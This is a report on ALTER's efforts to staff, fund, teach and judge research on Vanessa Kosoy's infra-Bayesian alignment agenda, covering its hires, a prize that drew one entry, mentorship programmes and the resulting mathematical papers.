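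There is no sign that anyone was unhappy with Szucs's work. His departure was still a setback for so small a group, because very few people know infra-Bayesian physicalism well enough to continue a project in it. Kosoy would have to train a replacement or recruit one of the few people who had already taught themselves the theory.

When the US project took on Alex Appel in the first half of 2024, he had been working with Kosoy for at least three years, and Filan names him as Kosoy's co-author on physicalism as well. He already knew the agenda and had shown that he could contribute to it.

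About a year later, in April 2025, Kosoy announced the paper *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Appel, who Kosoy says is the first author, presented it that summer at COLT, the main annual conference on learning theory. ALTER reports no other academic conference paper by any of the three hires. The paper extends decision-estimation methods to infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which is close to what Szucs had tentatively planned at the end of 2023. ALTER doesn't say whether Szucs contributed or whether Appel took the topic over from him.

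### Whether the changes helped

Both later hires fit ALTER's second change. Szucs had a project under way and an idea for the next one, and Kosoy must have had a clear idea of Appel's plans after years of joint work. The first change is harder to check. Guiding the American team's members was part of Kosoy's job once she was managing the team under the ARIA contract, but ALTER did not report how often they talked or how closely she followed their work.

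The results were also better after 2023, but ALTER had changed several things at once. Szucs and Appel seem to have known the agenda better than Weinstein did, and they had more secure funding and a manager formally responsible for them. Any of these could explain the improvement. Appel's results are especially weak evidence that the changes worked, because he had already helped to found the theory without them. He would probably have done well under the terms of the 2022 call, which asked for someone able to produce results with almost no guidance.

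Chance could also explain the pattern. If exactly one of three hires disappoints and the order is random, that hire comes first a third of the time. ALTER never gave a verdict on Szucs or Appel comparable to its remark about the first hire, so even the count of one disappointment in three depends on an outsider's reading of their publications. ALTER may have learned from a mistake, or it may have been unlucky once and then hired a founder of the theory. The three cases fit both explanations about equally well.

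### The choices a sponsor faces

A sponsor who wants more people to work on an agenda like Kosoy's can hire a proven mathematician and teach them the agenda, or hire someone who already knows it. People who already know it can start at once, but there are very few of them. There are many thousands of mathematicians, but each would need months of learning before producing anything, and some would find they didn't like the subject. By the end of 2023, ALTER had collected well over 100 responses from people interested in mathematical alignment. This shows plenty of interest, but not how many of the respondents could do the research, such as proving a regret bound.

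Hiring someone who already works on the agenda may also add less than it appears to. Appel was producing infra-Bayesian mathematics before he had this job, so the salary made a difference only if it let him spend more time on the work or kept him from leaving it. ALTER doesn't say how much time he could give to the agenda before 2024, so outsiders can't estimate that difference. A sponsor who hires a newcomer can be more confident that the work would not have happened anyway, but less confident that the newcomer will produce any.

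For a group that can pay only one or two people, the insider still seems the better choice. A failed hire wastes half the budget or more, as well as the time the remaining researchers spent on training. A sponsor that could pay five or six people would have more reason to take chances on outsiders, since one good hire could make up for several disappointing ones.

The sponsor also has to decide who chooses the problem. Mathematicians usually work best on questions they find interesting, and a manager who assigns a problem may well assign one that turns out to be impossible. But a newcomer choosing freely may spend a year on something that matters little to the agenda. Asking for a concrete plan before hiring is a reasonable compromise. The plan will probably change, but a candidate can't write a good one without understanding the open problems, so it also tests the candidate's understanding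 and costs less than a year's salary.

Another ALTER project shows that freedom can work for a researcher who brings their own agenda. ALTER met Ram Rachum through its 2022 conference and made him its first AI safety fellow. He worked with academics in Israel and researchers at DeepMind to study cooperation among AI agents, and published monthly updates. By the end of 2023 he had helped run a conference on disobedience in AI and written several papers, including one accepted by AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. ALTER did not have to teach him a new theory, and other people in his field could advise him. Newcomers to infra-Bayesianism had to learn a new theory, and almost no one except Kosoy and Appel could help them.

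That scarcity also affects who should manage the researchers. In June 2023 ALTER called the post of research manager "critical", but had no money to fill it and expected a suitable candidate to be hard to find. A manager could have kept projects moving, noticed when somebody was stuck and made sure results reached a journal. But judging whether a half-finished infra-Bayesian proof is worth another three months requires knowing the theory well, and anyone who knows it that well would probably be more useful proving theorems.

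Manheim couldn't easily fill the gap. ALTER wrote that even with more conventional safety research, he screened proposals himself but had limited ability to judge difficult cases, and relied on informal advice from researchers elsewhere. ALTER didn't report hiring a research manager in any of its updates from the following two years, and Kosoy managed the team herself.

This saved a salary but took up the time of Kosoy, the person the agenda could least do without. Besides her posts at ALTER and CORAL, she is a doctoral student at the Technion, though she describes her doctoral research and her work for the two organisations as the same. In mid-2025 she was also mentoring a newcomer, working with another mathematician on a separate problem and publishing papers of her own. She could probably also manage one or two experienced colleagues. A larger team, or a single beginner who needed a lot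 of help, would have left her less time for her own mathematics.

### Looking for a third researcher

After Szucs left, CORAL was again just Kosoy and Appel, who had worked together since before ALTER existed. Three years of hiring had given them salaries and some temporary help, but no permanent colleagues.

Kosoy posted her request for money to hire a third researcher on Manifund, a website where donors choose which projects to fund. The request raised no money and received no comments. She most likely wrote it between Szucs's departure and 17 March 2026, by which time it was online.

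Kosoy asked for about a year's salary, plus the costs of employment, administration and conference travel. In 2022 she had wanted someone who could work with minimal or no guidance. Now the project's three goals were to find a suitable researcher, train them, and work with them on new papers. The training goal is the best evidence that she took the first of ALTER's two lessons seriously, since she was still planning for it at least two years later.

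The second lesson was harder to apply because Kosoy named no candidate, so donors had no individual plan to assess and had to trust her to find someone suitable. She listed three ways the project could fail: CORAL might not find anyone suitable, it might hire someone without enough skill, or the chosen line of research might be largely unsuccessful. The first two are recruitment problems, and she did not explain how she would search for candidates or test them.

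She also made little effort to persuade donors. When asked for the team's track record, she answered that it had "produced much relevant research over the years", without naming any papers. A donor browsing the site would not have known about the COLT paper unless they already followed the agenda. The lack of donations is therefore weak evidence of what informed funders thought of the research.

CORAL may have hired someone since. The most recent recruitment Kosoy lists in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* is a call, dated 14 January 2026 and now closed, for people to join her mentorship at PIBBSS, a research programme that also trains newcomers to AI safety. The mentorship is not a job at CORAL, though a mentee might eventually become a colleague. ALTER announced no new researcher in its mid-2026 update, but by then it was leaving news of the team's research to CORAL.

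## Offering a prize for progress on stated problems

In September 2022, five months after Kosoy's call for a mathematician, ALTER promised $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. Kosoy wrote that her main reason for organising the prize was to find people to hire. ALTER would consider the winners for a research job but did not guarantee them one.

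A prize is attractive to a small charity because it costs almost nothing if nobody produces a good enough result, whereas a salary pays for a researcher's time whether or not any mathematics comes of it. It also lets the sponsor judge finished work, which is much better evidence of ability than a CV. The contestants bear the risk instead, since they may work for months and get nothing.

Contestants could submit a preprint or posts on LessWrong, a discussion site that many alignment researchers read. Teams could enter and share the money. Work published in academic venues would also count, according to a reply in the comments.

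The prize was not open to anyone ALTER employed or supported, its directors, the judges, or the judges' partners and closest relatives. These are normal precautions against favouritism, but in such a small field they also ruled out Kosoy and Appel, as well as Weinstein once ALTER had hired him.

### The eight topics

A submission had to contribute to the mathematical theory of one of these topics:

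- Kosoy's definition of intelligence, which measures how unlikely a randomly chosen program is to do as well as the agent;
- models, based on that definition, of how an AI could learn what somebody values;
- any of the research directions listed at the end of the work on infra-Bayesian physicalism;
- infra-Bayesian logic, a formal language for hypotheses that leave part of the world open, and its use in learning from reward;
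- the behaviour of learning agents in population games, where players face opponents from a large group, and whether infra-Bayesianism helps with the grain-of-truth problem;
- conjectures that connect superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike, with "thermodynamic" equilibria, in which players choose partly at random;
- infra-Bayesian Turing reinforcement learning, where the agent has a computer on which it can run programs and learn from the results;
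- learning with traps.

Most of these problems appeared only in Kosoy's research. A game theorist would have recognised some of the terms but would have had to read her posts to learn what needed proving. The problem of traps was probably the easiest for an outsider to approach, because it needs only standard ideas from learning theory and computer science.

### Learning when a mistake is permanent

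No learner can guarantee low regret when any untried action might be a trap, so a theory of learning with traps needs another standard. The usual candidate is *Bayes-optimality*. A Bayes-optimal agent assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and follows the policy with the highest expected reward, taking the risk of traps into account.

Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.5 a day. Another has a 90% chance of giving 1 a day and a 10% chance of breaking the machine at the first press. Over 100 days, the safe button yields 50, while the risky one has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. A Bayes-optimal agent presses the risky button, and one time in ten it destroys the machine. If it had assigned the good case a probability of only 40%, it would have chosen the safe button. Bayes-optimality is therefore only as reassuring as the agent's prior, because an agent that underestimates the probability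 of a trap can fall into it even if it plans perfectly.

The calculation for the two buttons takes one line, but planning can be much harder for a slightly more complicated machine, such as one with 50 levers. Each day the agent sets one lever up or down and can never change it. After the last lever is set, the machine either starts paying out every day or jams for good.

The machine is one of 200 models, all equally likely, and the agent gets no clue which one it has. Each model works if at least one of three particular levers is in the right position. One model might work if lever 4 is up, lever 17 is down or lever 32 is up.

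The Bayes-optimal plan is the setting that works on the most models. There are 2⁵⁰ settings, or about a million billion. Finding out whether any of them works on all 200 models is an example of a problem called *3-SAT*. Nobody has found a method that solves 3-SAT quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have none so far, so most computer scientists believe it doesn't exist. A fast general method for Bayes-optimal planning would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which makes Bayes-optimal planning what computer scientists call *NP-hard*.

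The agent has to solve this puzzle because its choices are permanent. If it could reset the levers, it could first try a setting that suits the first model, which is easy to find because only one lever has to be right. If the machine jammed, the agent could reset the levers and try a setting that suits the second model, and so on. It would succeed after at most 199 failures, and that loss would become negligible if the machine then ran for long enough. With permanent levers, the agent has only one attempt, so it has to find the best compromise among all the models in advance.

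ALTER suggested avoiding the NP-hardness by studying *finite-state policies*. Such a policy has a fixed number of internal states, which serve as its memory. The current state determines the agent's action, and that state and the next observation together determine the next state. With two states, two actions and two possible observations, there are 2² × 2⁴ = 64 such policies, however long the task lasts. An agent could calculate the expected reward of each and choose the best.

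On the machine with 50 levers, where the agent observes nothing useful, a two-state policy can produce only six patterns, including all up, all down and the two ways of alternating. The best of the six works on at least half of the 200 models, because every model accepts all up or all down. But a more irregular pattern, which no two-state policy can produce, might work on all 200.

Comparing the agent with others of limited memory seems a reasonable standard, since every real agent has limited memory, but it doesn't remove the computational difficulty. With two actions and two observations, three states already allow 5,832 policies, and ten states allow about 10²³, far too many to check one by one. A strong entry could have given a fast way to find a nearly optimal policy without checking them all, or proved that none exists.

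ALTER also suggested starting from a safe baseline policy. An agent could begin by copying someone who already runs the machine without jamming it, then change a lever only when it had good evidence that the change was harmless. This would let it act before solving the whole planning problem. But somebody has to supply the baseline, which is hardest in new situations, where people don't know what is safe either.

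### What the judges wanted

A submission needed either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or a new, unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". Accepting definitions made sense for a young theory, where the right concept can matter more than a clever proof. For instance, the definition of a credal-set hypothesis made a family of later theorems possible.

As examples for entrants, ALTER listed earlier results that it would have considered substantial when they were new. These were two theorems about learning from rewards that the agent cannot perceive, one theorem about forecasting with incomplete models, and basic definitions in physicalism and the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism, with theorems about them. All came from Kosoy or Appel, and some are among the foundations of the agenda. A newcomer would reasonably have concluded that a small lemma or a worked example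 would not be enough.

Kosoy would choose three finalists, and four judges would each score them from 0 to 4. The judges were Kosoy, Appel, Filan and Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher. A submission needed 12 of a possible 16 points to win.

A submission needed a total of at least 12 from the four judges to qualify for the prize. Four scores of 3 would have been enough, as would three scores of 4 and a 0, so one judge could not veto a submission that the other three thought excellent. Scores of 4, 4, 3 and 0 would have failed because they total 11. If several submissions qualified, the one with the highest total would take all the money, and ALTER would split it only in a tie.

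Any two judges could give at most 8 points, so a submission needed at least 4 from the other two. Kosoy and Appel could therefore block a submission together, and so could Filan and Shimi. This balance was sensible because the two founders were best placed to tell whether a result was new and difficult, while the other two judges gave some protection against the founders' preferences. That protection was weaker in the first phase, because Kosoy chose the finalists alone.

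### One submission

While the contest was open, a reader asked where to find the entries and was told there were none so far. The contest received "exactly one submission", which was not good enough to win, according to a later reply in the comments under ALTER's announcement. The reply most likely came from Kosoy, who ran the contest. There is no public record of who entered or which topic they chose. ALTER had said from the beginning that it would keep the scores private, so outsiders cannot tell how close the submission came to winning.

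ALTER does not seem to have explained what happened to the $50,000. At the start of 2023, it wrote that it was funding the prize but had a smaller financial cushion and could support less additional work. ALTER could probably have used the money elsewhere once the contest ended, unless a donor had given it specifically for the prize.

### Why so few people entered

Only one commenter on the announcement gave a reason for not entering, saying they were "far from good enough" to contribute anything meaningful. Another praised the deadline, which was more than a year away, because other contests had closed before they could take part. These comments are the only direct evidence of why turnout was poor. They suggest that difficulty mattered more than the time allowed, but two people who chose to comment are a tiny sample.

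A rough calculation shows why an able mathematician might have stayed away. Suppose that learning the theory and proving something in it would take six months. At $60,000 a year, the lowest salary Kosoy had offered that spring, six months is worth $30,000, so a contestant would need a 60% chance of winning $50,000 to break even. At $180,000, the highest salary she had offered, the same work is worth $90,000, and even a certain win would not cover it.

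Some people would have entered for the possible job or because they enjoyed the mathematics. The job became less attractive two months after the announcement, when FTX collapsed. Anyone who entered only for the prize would have needed to be unusually confident, or to have a suitable result nearly finished.

ALTER promised no mentoring, and Kosoy thought one advantage of the contest was that it would identify people who could work with little guidance. The lack of help probably deterred some contestants. But Kosoy expected to be available to comment on well-written proposals, so a contestant could have checked that a problem was eligible before spending months on it.

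It is also possible that hardly anyone was able to win. Szucs might have been a contender, since physicalism was one of the eight topics, but the US project found and hired him without a contest.

### Contests with more entries

The AI Alignment Prize, funded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was much easier to enter. It accepted technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about alignment, and its organisers divided the money among several people. They had planned to give away $5,000 in the first round, at the end of 2017. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *Announcement* that they tripled the sum because they received so many good entries.

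Another contest, AI Alignment Awards, was more like ALTER's prize because it also set specific problems. These were how to prevent or detect *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and how to design systems that let people correct them or shut them down. The organizers offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work but said most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Contestants didn't need experience in AI safety.

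| Contest | What it asked for | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | Ideas about alignment | Over 40 | $15,000 among six winners |
| AI Alignment Prize, third round (2018) | Ideas about alignment | Entries from 12 people | $10,000 between two winners |
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round (2018) | Ideas about alignment | 10 | $20,000 in four prizes |
| AI Alignment Awards | Proposals on two problems | 118 | Seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000 |
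| ALTER's prize (2022–2023) | A hard theorem or an important definition on one of eight topics | 1 | None |

ALTER offered more money than the AI Alignment Prize paid out in any of these rounds but attracted far fewer entries, so a larger prize evidently does not make up for a much harder task. AI Alignment Awards also set specific problems and received 118 submissions, so specific problems need not put people off, at least when they can write a proposal without first learning a new branch of mathematics.

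The AI Alignment Prize also gives some evidence about deadlines. After the third round, the organisers thought that two and a half months might have been too short, so they kept the fourth open for five and a half. *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev's post about the fourth round, reports only 10 entries. They had limited each person to one entry, so this is best compared with the previous round's 12 participants, but the extra time clearly did not attract many entrants. ALTER allowed more than a year, and there is little reason to think that another six months would have helped.

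The prize failed by Kosoy's own standard because nobody won it. She wanted a substantial result and someone to hire, so the number of entries is a poor measure of success. One excellent submission would have served her better than a hundred weak ones, which would also have taken up her time.

Kosoy herself had won $7,500, the first prize in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize, for her 2018 description of the learning-theoretic agenda. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. They did not mention any theorem, but particularly valued her explanation of why she chose the problems she worked on, which they thought would encourage productive disagreement. Her essay might well have been ineligible for the prize she designed four years later, which did not reward good explanation.

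By 2022, good explanation was one of the agenda's greatest needs. Kosoy could have kept the large prize and added a few smaller ones, perhaps $2,000 each, for a readable account of a known proof or for partial progress on one of the topics. ALTER called the $50,000 "the main prize" but described no smaller ones. Smaller prizes would have meant more work for the judges, but they would have given the reader who felt unable to contribute something realistic to attempt. Some of those who tried might later have been able to prove a theorem.

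### A prize for work done in Israel

ALTER's next prize was for AI safety research done in Israel and was unrelated to Kosoy's agenda. ALTER established it in 2025 as an annual prize with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence (IAAI). The computer scientists Reuth Mirsky, Sarah Keren and Scott Aaronson agreed to review the papers in the final stage.

Yonatan Slutzky, Yotam Alexander, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen won the first prize for *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned With Clean Labels*. Structured state space models are a type of neural network for processing sequences. Training often leads such a network to a solution that also works on new data, even when many other solutions would fit the training data equally well. The paper is about how adding certain training examples can spoil this tendency, even when they are all correctly labeled. The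 prize was open to any approach, and in this case it went to mathematical work on the theory of learning.

Two other papers received honourable mentions. One, by Ofir Cohen and colleagues, presents a framework for assessing how aware language models are of information security. The other is about hidden bias in language models. According to Technion's *Congratulations to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi* (2026), some models appear fair only because they decline to answer sensitive questions. The researchers prompted these models to answer and found stereotypes that the usual tests had missed.

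Contestants for this prize could submit papers they had written for other reasons, so entering took very little extra work. The paper on hidden bias, for instance, was also accepted for a talk at AAAI, a large AI conference. ALTER's earlier contest had required most people to start a new line of research.

However, rewarding existing work may not change what anyone studies. In mid-2026 ALTER said it was pleased to have helped create an incentive for safety research in Israel, and hoped the prize would make that research more visible. Visibility is the more plausible benefit of the first round, since the authors had probably done most of their work before they heard of the prize. The prize would take longer to influence what people study, but ALTER and IAAI have at least made that possible by repeating it, with a second deadline on 30 December 2026.

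## Training newcomers and explaining the mathematics

Most mathematicians would have had to learn infra-Bayesianism before they could enter Kosoy's contest or take the job she advertised. At the start of 2022, the main source was the founders' long forum posts, which assume topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. Many mathematicians know these subjects, but the posts also introduce a lot of new mathematics.

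The rule for learning from an observation is a good example. In the introduction that they signed as Diffractor and Vanessa, Appel and Kosoy use a coin to show why a set of probability distributions is not enough. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". One of two sets of rules applies, and the agent has no probabilities for which:

- Under the Copy rules, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 for naming the other.
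- Under the Reverse Heads rules, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps under Copy and does no harm under Reverse Heads. If it also plans to say "heads" when the coin lands heads, it expects 1 under Copy but only 0.25 under Reverse Heads. If it plans to say "tails" however the coin lands, it expects 0.5 under Copy and 0.75 under Reverse Heads. The second plan has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25, so the agent should always say "tails".

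Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets about tails, each answer earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other, and it has no reason to follow its plan. To stay consistent, it must remember that the tails branch contributed 0.5 to its expected reward under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse Heads. The full theory therefore attaches an extra number to each member of the set, though this example motivates only the first definition.

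### Early attempts to explain the theory

In March 2022, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, wrote that several people he had talked to had "bounced off" the existing posts. Demski, an alignment researcher who thought the theory very promising, had carefully read the first three posts and still could not apply the ideas with confidence. He and Kosoy wanted to hire someone to write more accessible explanations, help with a textbook and exercises, and edit new posts.

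The candidate had to be able to understand the mathematics fully, so anyone suitable could probably also have done research. The next day, Rogers passed the advertisement on to a group of category theorists (*Infrabayesianism*, 2022), so it reached professional mathematicians who may not have seen Kosoy's call for a researcher a month later.

Demski did not name a funder or a salary. One reader warned that pay would matter to people who were undecided, and another guessed that a few hundred hours of such work might cost $50,000 to $100,000. Nothing connects the job with ALTER, which had not yet announced its launch. When someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced anything, the answer was "Yes", with no details.

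Appel had meanwhile written exercises that let readers reinvent much of the theory. He had held them back because he needed people to test them, and few had worked through them all. He published the first sheet, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, in the late summer of 2022, after Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen had added definitions, proof sketches and commentary. Appel mentored the three in a summer fellowship run by SERI, a Stanford initiative on existential risk, where they did this work. The sheet leads to a theorem that connects two ways of describing the same belief, as a set of measures and as a rule that gives the worst-case value of any reward function.

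The fellowship team also made a series of introductory videos. They spent a combined 400 hours or so learning the theory and another 320 on the videos. If three people shared the learning equally, each spent over 130 hours on it, or more than three weeks of full-time work. This is a useful estimate of the time a newcomer needs to get started, though it covers only the basics and the team had help from one of the theory's founders.

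Some outsiders worked through the exercises. One reader published complete solutions on a blog, and another solved most of the sheet in the comments. But Appel admitted that the first sheet was not closely related to much of the later research, so finishing it did not prepare anyone to work on an open problem.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 in March 2023 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. He announced the result six weeks later.

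### Lectures and a new introduction

Kosoy published a reading list for the agenda in November 2023. In October 2024, when she was on ALTER's staff, she posted *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*. They were recorded while she was teaching newcomers at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. MATS provided the students, and its staff helped make the recordings possible. Kosoy's spouse, Marcus Ogren, edited them. The lectures leave out infra-Bayesian physicalism, and Kosoy apologised for the poor sound.

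The later lectures that Szucs organised with Alex Flint cover ordinary statistical learning theory, which people need before starting on Kosoy's own work. They may well come from the online course that ALTER ran with the Monastic Academy in spring 2025. When the recordings of *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* appeared that October, one of the people involved said there were no plans to repeat the course.

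The founders now send beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of their own sequence. Gelb starts with the motivation and ordinary reinforcement learning, then generalises each idea to the infra-Bayesian case. Parts of her sequence appeared in May and August 2025, and Kosoy said that October that it was not quite finished. The theory was therefore about five years old before it had an introduction that its founders recommend. ALTER hired its first mathematician, ran its prize and lost Szucs before most of Gelb's sequence existed.

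### From a list of names to a mentor

ALTER's own attempt to find newcomers was a list of people interested in mathematical alignment, which it gathered in 2023. After well over 100 people responded, ALTER began putting some of them in touch with each other and asked anyone already doing relevant work to sign up too. This was sensible and took little effort, but ALTER has not reported any project or hire that came out of it. Most people who sign such a list probably need teaching more than introductions.

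Kosoy had also planned to bring researchers to Israel for a short internship. In October 2023 she wrote in *Agent foundations track in MATS* that she had postponed it indefinitely because of the war. She suggested that anyone who had considered it apply to work with her through MATS, which she had joined at the last moment.

Kosoy had already mentored a MATS cohort in the winter of 2022, and by October 2023 one of those scholars had a long-term position working on the agenda. This was almost certainly Szucs, who posted a MATS project on quantum logic in February 2023 and joined ALTER's sister project in the US later that year. The sister project therefore seems to have found its first researcher through a programme run by another organisation. Viktoria Malyasova, who had helped test Appel's exercises, published a post on population games in March 2023 that may have come from the same cohort.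 Kosoy said her scholars' most impressive work was still unpublished.

The next cohort, in early 2024, included Ali Cataltepe and the scholar who wrote about haggling. ALTER mentioned both scholars' results in its May update, but had not paid for either. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports this kind of research, gave a grant for Cataltepe's project.

According to ALTER, Kosoy mentored Matthias Mayer at PIBBSS in 2025. ALTER did not describe his project. It had also said that she might mentor at another programme, ATHENA, but did not later report that she had.

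### The programme that did not run

In February 2025 Kosoy tried to set up a programme of her own. In *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*, she proposed taking two to four people from the end of May to the end of August. They would receive a stipend, talk to her by video every week, and meet for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. The best participants would be leading candidates for any grants or jobs she managed to create.

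As in the 2022 job call, applicants needed experience proving original theorems. They would also have to solve several mathematical problems as a test. Each participant would then choose a project from Kosoy's list. Typically, they would take an idea that existed only in outline and explain it in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps with some basic results. This was a good task because the agenda badly needed clearer writing, and a newcomer could finish something useful in three months without having to prove a major theorem.

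The programme did not run. Kosoy later added that it lacked funding that year, and directed people to PIBBSS. She had not said how much she needed. At $60,000 a year, the lowest salary she had offered in 2022, three months' pay for two to four people would cost $30,000 to $60,000, before travel. That is close to the $50,000 that ALTER had promised for a single prize. A summer of supervised work by several mathematicians looks like a better use of that much money.

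### Infra-Bayesian haggling

The scholar's May 2024 post, *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, is about how two learning agents might come to cooperate even though neither can fully model the other. Kosoy had the idea, and the scholar expanded her draft into the post.

The main example is the prisoner's dilemma, which two agents play every day without end. If both cooperate, each earns 2. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Each agent earns more when both cooperate than when both defect, but on any single day each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

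Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the other. A hypothesis specifies which moves are possible in each situation but gives no probabilities, so a single impossible move refutes it. The agent calculates how much it could guarantee itself if each hypothesis were true. In *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, it then repeats these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that experience has refuted.
2. Among the rest, choose one with the highest guaranteed reward, using prior probabilities to pick at random if several are tied.
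3. Play the best policy for that hypothesis until something refutes it.

The agent is optimistic when choosing between hypotheses but assumes the worst about anything its chosen hypothesis leaves open. It starts with a high demand and lowers it when results fall short of it.

Suppose both agents have the same three hypotheses. The first is that the other player always cooperates, so the agent can get 3 a day by defecting. The second is that the other player cooperates on any day when the agent does, so the agent can guarantee itself 2 a day by cooperating. The third is that anything may happen, so the agent can guarantee itself only 1 a day, by defecting.

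On day one, both agents demand 3 and defect, so both discard the hypothesis that the other always cooperates. On day two, they demand 2 and cooperate. Nothing refutes the hypothesis behind this choice, so they earn 2 a day from then on. This outcome is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning neither agent could do better without the other doing worse.

A small difference between the agents can spoil this. The first agent might have an extra hypothesis that, from day two, the second will always cooperate as long as the first defects only every second day. If that were true, the first agent would earn (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 a day. On day two, it defects while the second cooperates, so the second gives up its demand for 2 and defects from then on. On day three, the first agent cooperates as planned and earns nothing, so it gives up its demands for both 2.5 and 2. From day four, both defect forever and earn 1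 a day.

The scholar's remedy is to give the agents many *password hypotheses*. Each predicts that after the agent has played a particular sequence of moves, the other will cooperate as long as the agent does. If one attempt at cooperation fails, the agents can try other passwords. If both agents finish their passwords at the same time, they start cooperating and have no reason to stop. With enough passwords of different lengths, this coincidence becomes likely.

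The post proves a more modest claim. If one of an agent's hypotheses is true and the agent is patient enough, it earns on average at least nearly what that hypothesis guarantees. The proof assumes there are no traps, meaning that the agent can always get back to its starting position. That assumption fails against a player who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The haggler earns 3 from its opening move against this player and at most 1 a day afterwards, when it could have earned 2 a day.

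Efficient cooperation is still a conjecture. For two players, the scholar expects the agents to settle either near an efficient outcome or in a position where one of them gets no more than it could have secured against any opponent. If the agents' priors are very different, they will most likely both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. With more than two players, the problem is harder because some may form coalitions against the rest. The hypotheses also leave out chance, so an agent can represent a player who defects at random on 1% of days only by assuming that anything may happen.

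Kosoy later reviewed the post and disclosed that she was hardly impartial. She called the idea potentially important because standard game theory allows a huge range of efficient and inefficient outcomes in repeated games, whereas haggling would typically lead to an efficient one. But she considered the argument that agents would reach an efficient outcome "pretty informal", without even a rigorous conjecture. She also pointed to similar earlier work on agents that adjust their aspirations. The post is best seen as a well-explained research problem, which is what Kosoy later wanted from participants in her own programme.

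### Time complexity for deterministic string machines

Cataltepe worked on a different obstacle, the size of a learner's hypotheses. Suppose a building has 20 lights, each on or off. Twenty small machines with two states each can track them, using 40 states in all. A single machine that tracks the whole building needs 2²⁰ states, or just over a million. Many learning algorithms take longer the more states a hypothesis has, so they would be slow on this building even though its description is short.

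*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) develops a language for building large machines out of small ones. The language's basic component is a *transducer*, a device with a limited number of internal states that reads an input and assembles an output. Diagrams of boxes and wires can show how transducers connect. A string machine can also output another string machine, which can then run, so the language can model computations that need more than a fixed amount of memory.

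This freedom can let a machine's output grow exponentially. If a machine starts with one symbol and doubles its output each time it reads an input symbol, 30 inputs produce over a billion symbols. According to the forum version, *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, nothing in Kosoy's original framework naturally ruled out such growth.

The paper solves this by assigning each component a *degree*, a whole number that works like a size. When components combine, their degrees add up, and the permitted operations cannot increase the total. Joining two copies of something normally doubles its degree, so the rule blocks repeated doubling unless the degree is zero. Cataltepe and Kosoy use such restrictions to prove that, under certain conditions, a machine's running time is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

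They call their results elementary, and these apply only to machines without randomness. They show how to keep some hypotheses manageable, but not that an agent can learn which one is true. Still, this is a proper mathematical contribution from a short placement, and UK AISI later cited string machines as an example of the kind of hypothesis language it wanted.

### Mentoring compared with hiring

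| | MATS or PIBBSS | Kosoy's planned programme | Direct hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The programme, apparently with Kosoy's involvement | Kosoy, using a mathematics test | Kosoy and the employer |
| Who pays | The programme or an outside funder such as BERI | Kosoy would have had to raise the money | ALTER or its US sister project |
| Length | A few months | Three months | Open-ended, if funding lasts |
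| What Kosoy can learn before offering a long-term job | How the person works on a small project | The same, plus a test result | Past work and plans, unless she already knows the person |

Mentoring through an existing programme was the better way for ALTER to meet unknown candidates. Other organisations handled the applications and paid most of the costs. A disappointing placement ended after a few months without anyone having to dismiss an employee. Kosoy could also see how well a scholar understood the theory, which is hard to judge from the scholar's theorems in another field.

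This seems to have worked at least once, because Kosoy had probably already supervised Szucs when the US project hired him. There is no sign that she had a similar trial period with Weinstein. But people who do well in a placement still need a job afterwards. By 2025 Kosoy could tell outstanding participants only that she would be "seeking to create" positions, and a good mathematician with a firm offer elsewhere had little reason to wait.

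The outside programmes paid for scholars but did not provide another expert in infra-Bayesianism, so Kosoy still had to do most of the teaching. Exercises and a good introduction reduce the teaching every later student needs, which is a strong reason to fund them early, but ALTER mostly left the work of producing them to others.

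## Checking the results: guarantees for learners with incomplete models

Two papers come closest to the core of the agenda because they prove that a learner can do well even when its hypotheses describe only part of the world. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) studies repeated choices between options. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a more general theory that also covers short sequences of linked decisions.

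Both papers passed academic review, so confidence in these theorems doesn't depend only on ALTER or Kosoy. Kosoy submitted *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in November 2024 and revised it in April 2025, and the journal published it that July. It is a shorter version of her 2024 master's thesis of the same title. Appel and Kosoy's paper fills 83 pages of the COLT proceedings. The journal's review was probably more thorough, because conference reviewers may not have time to check every proof in a paper that long.

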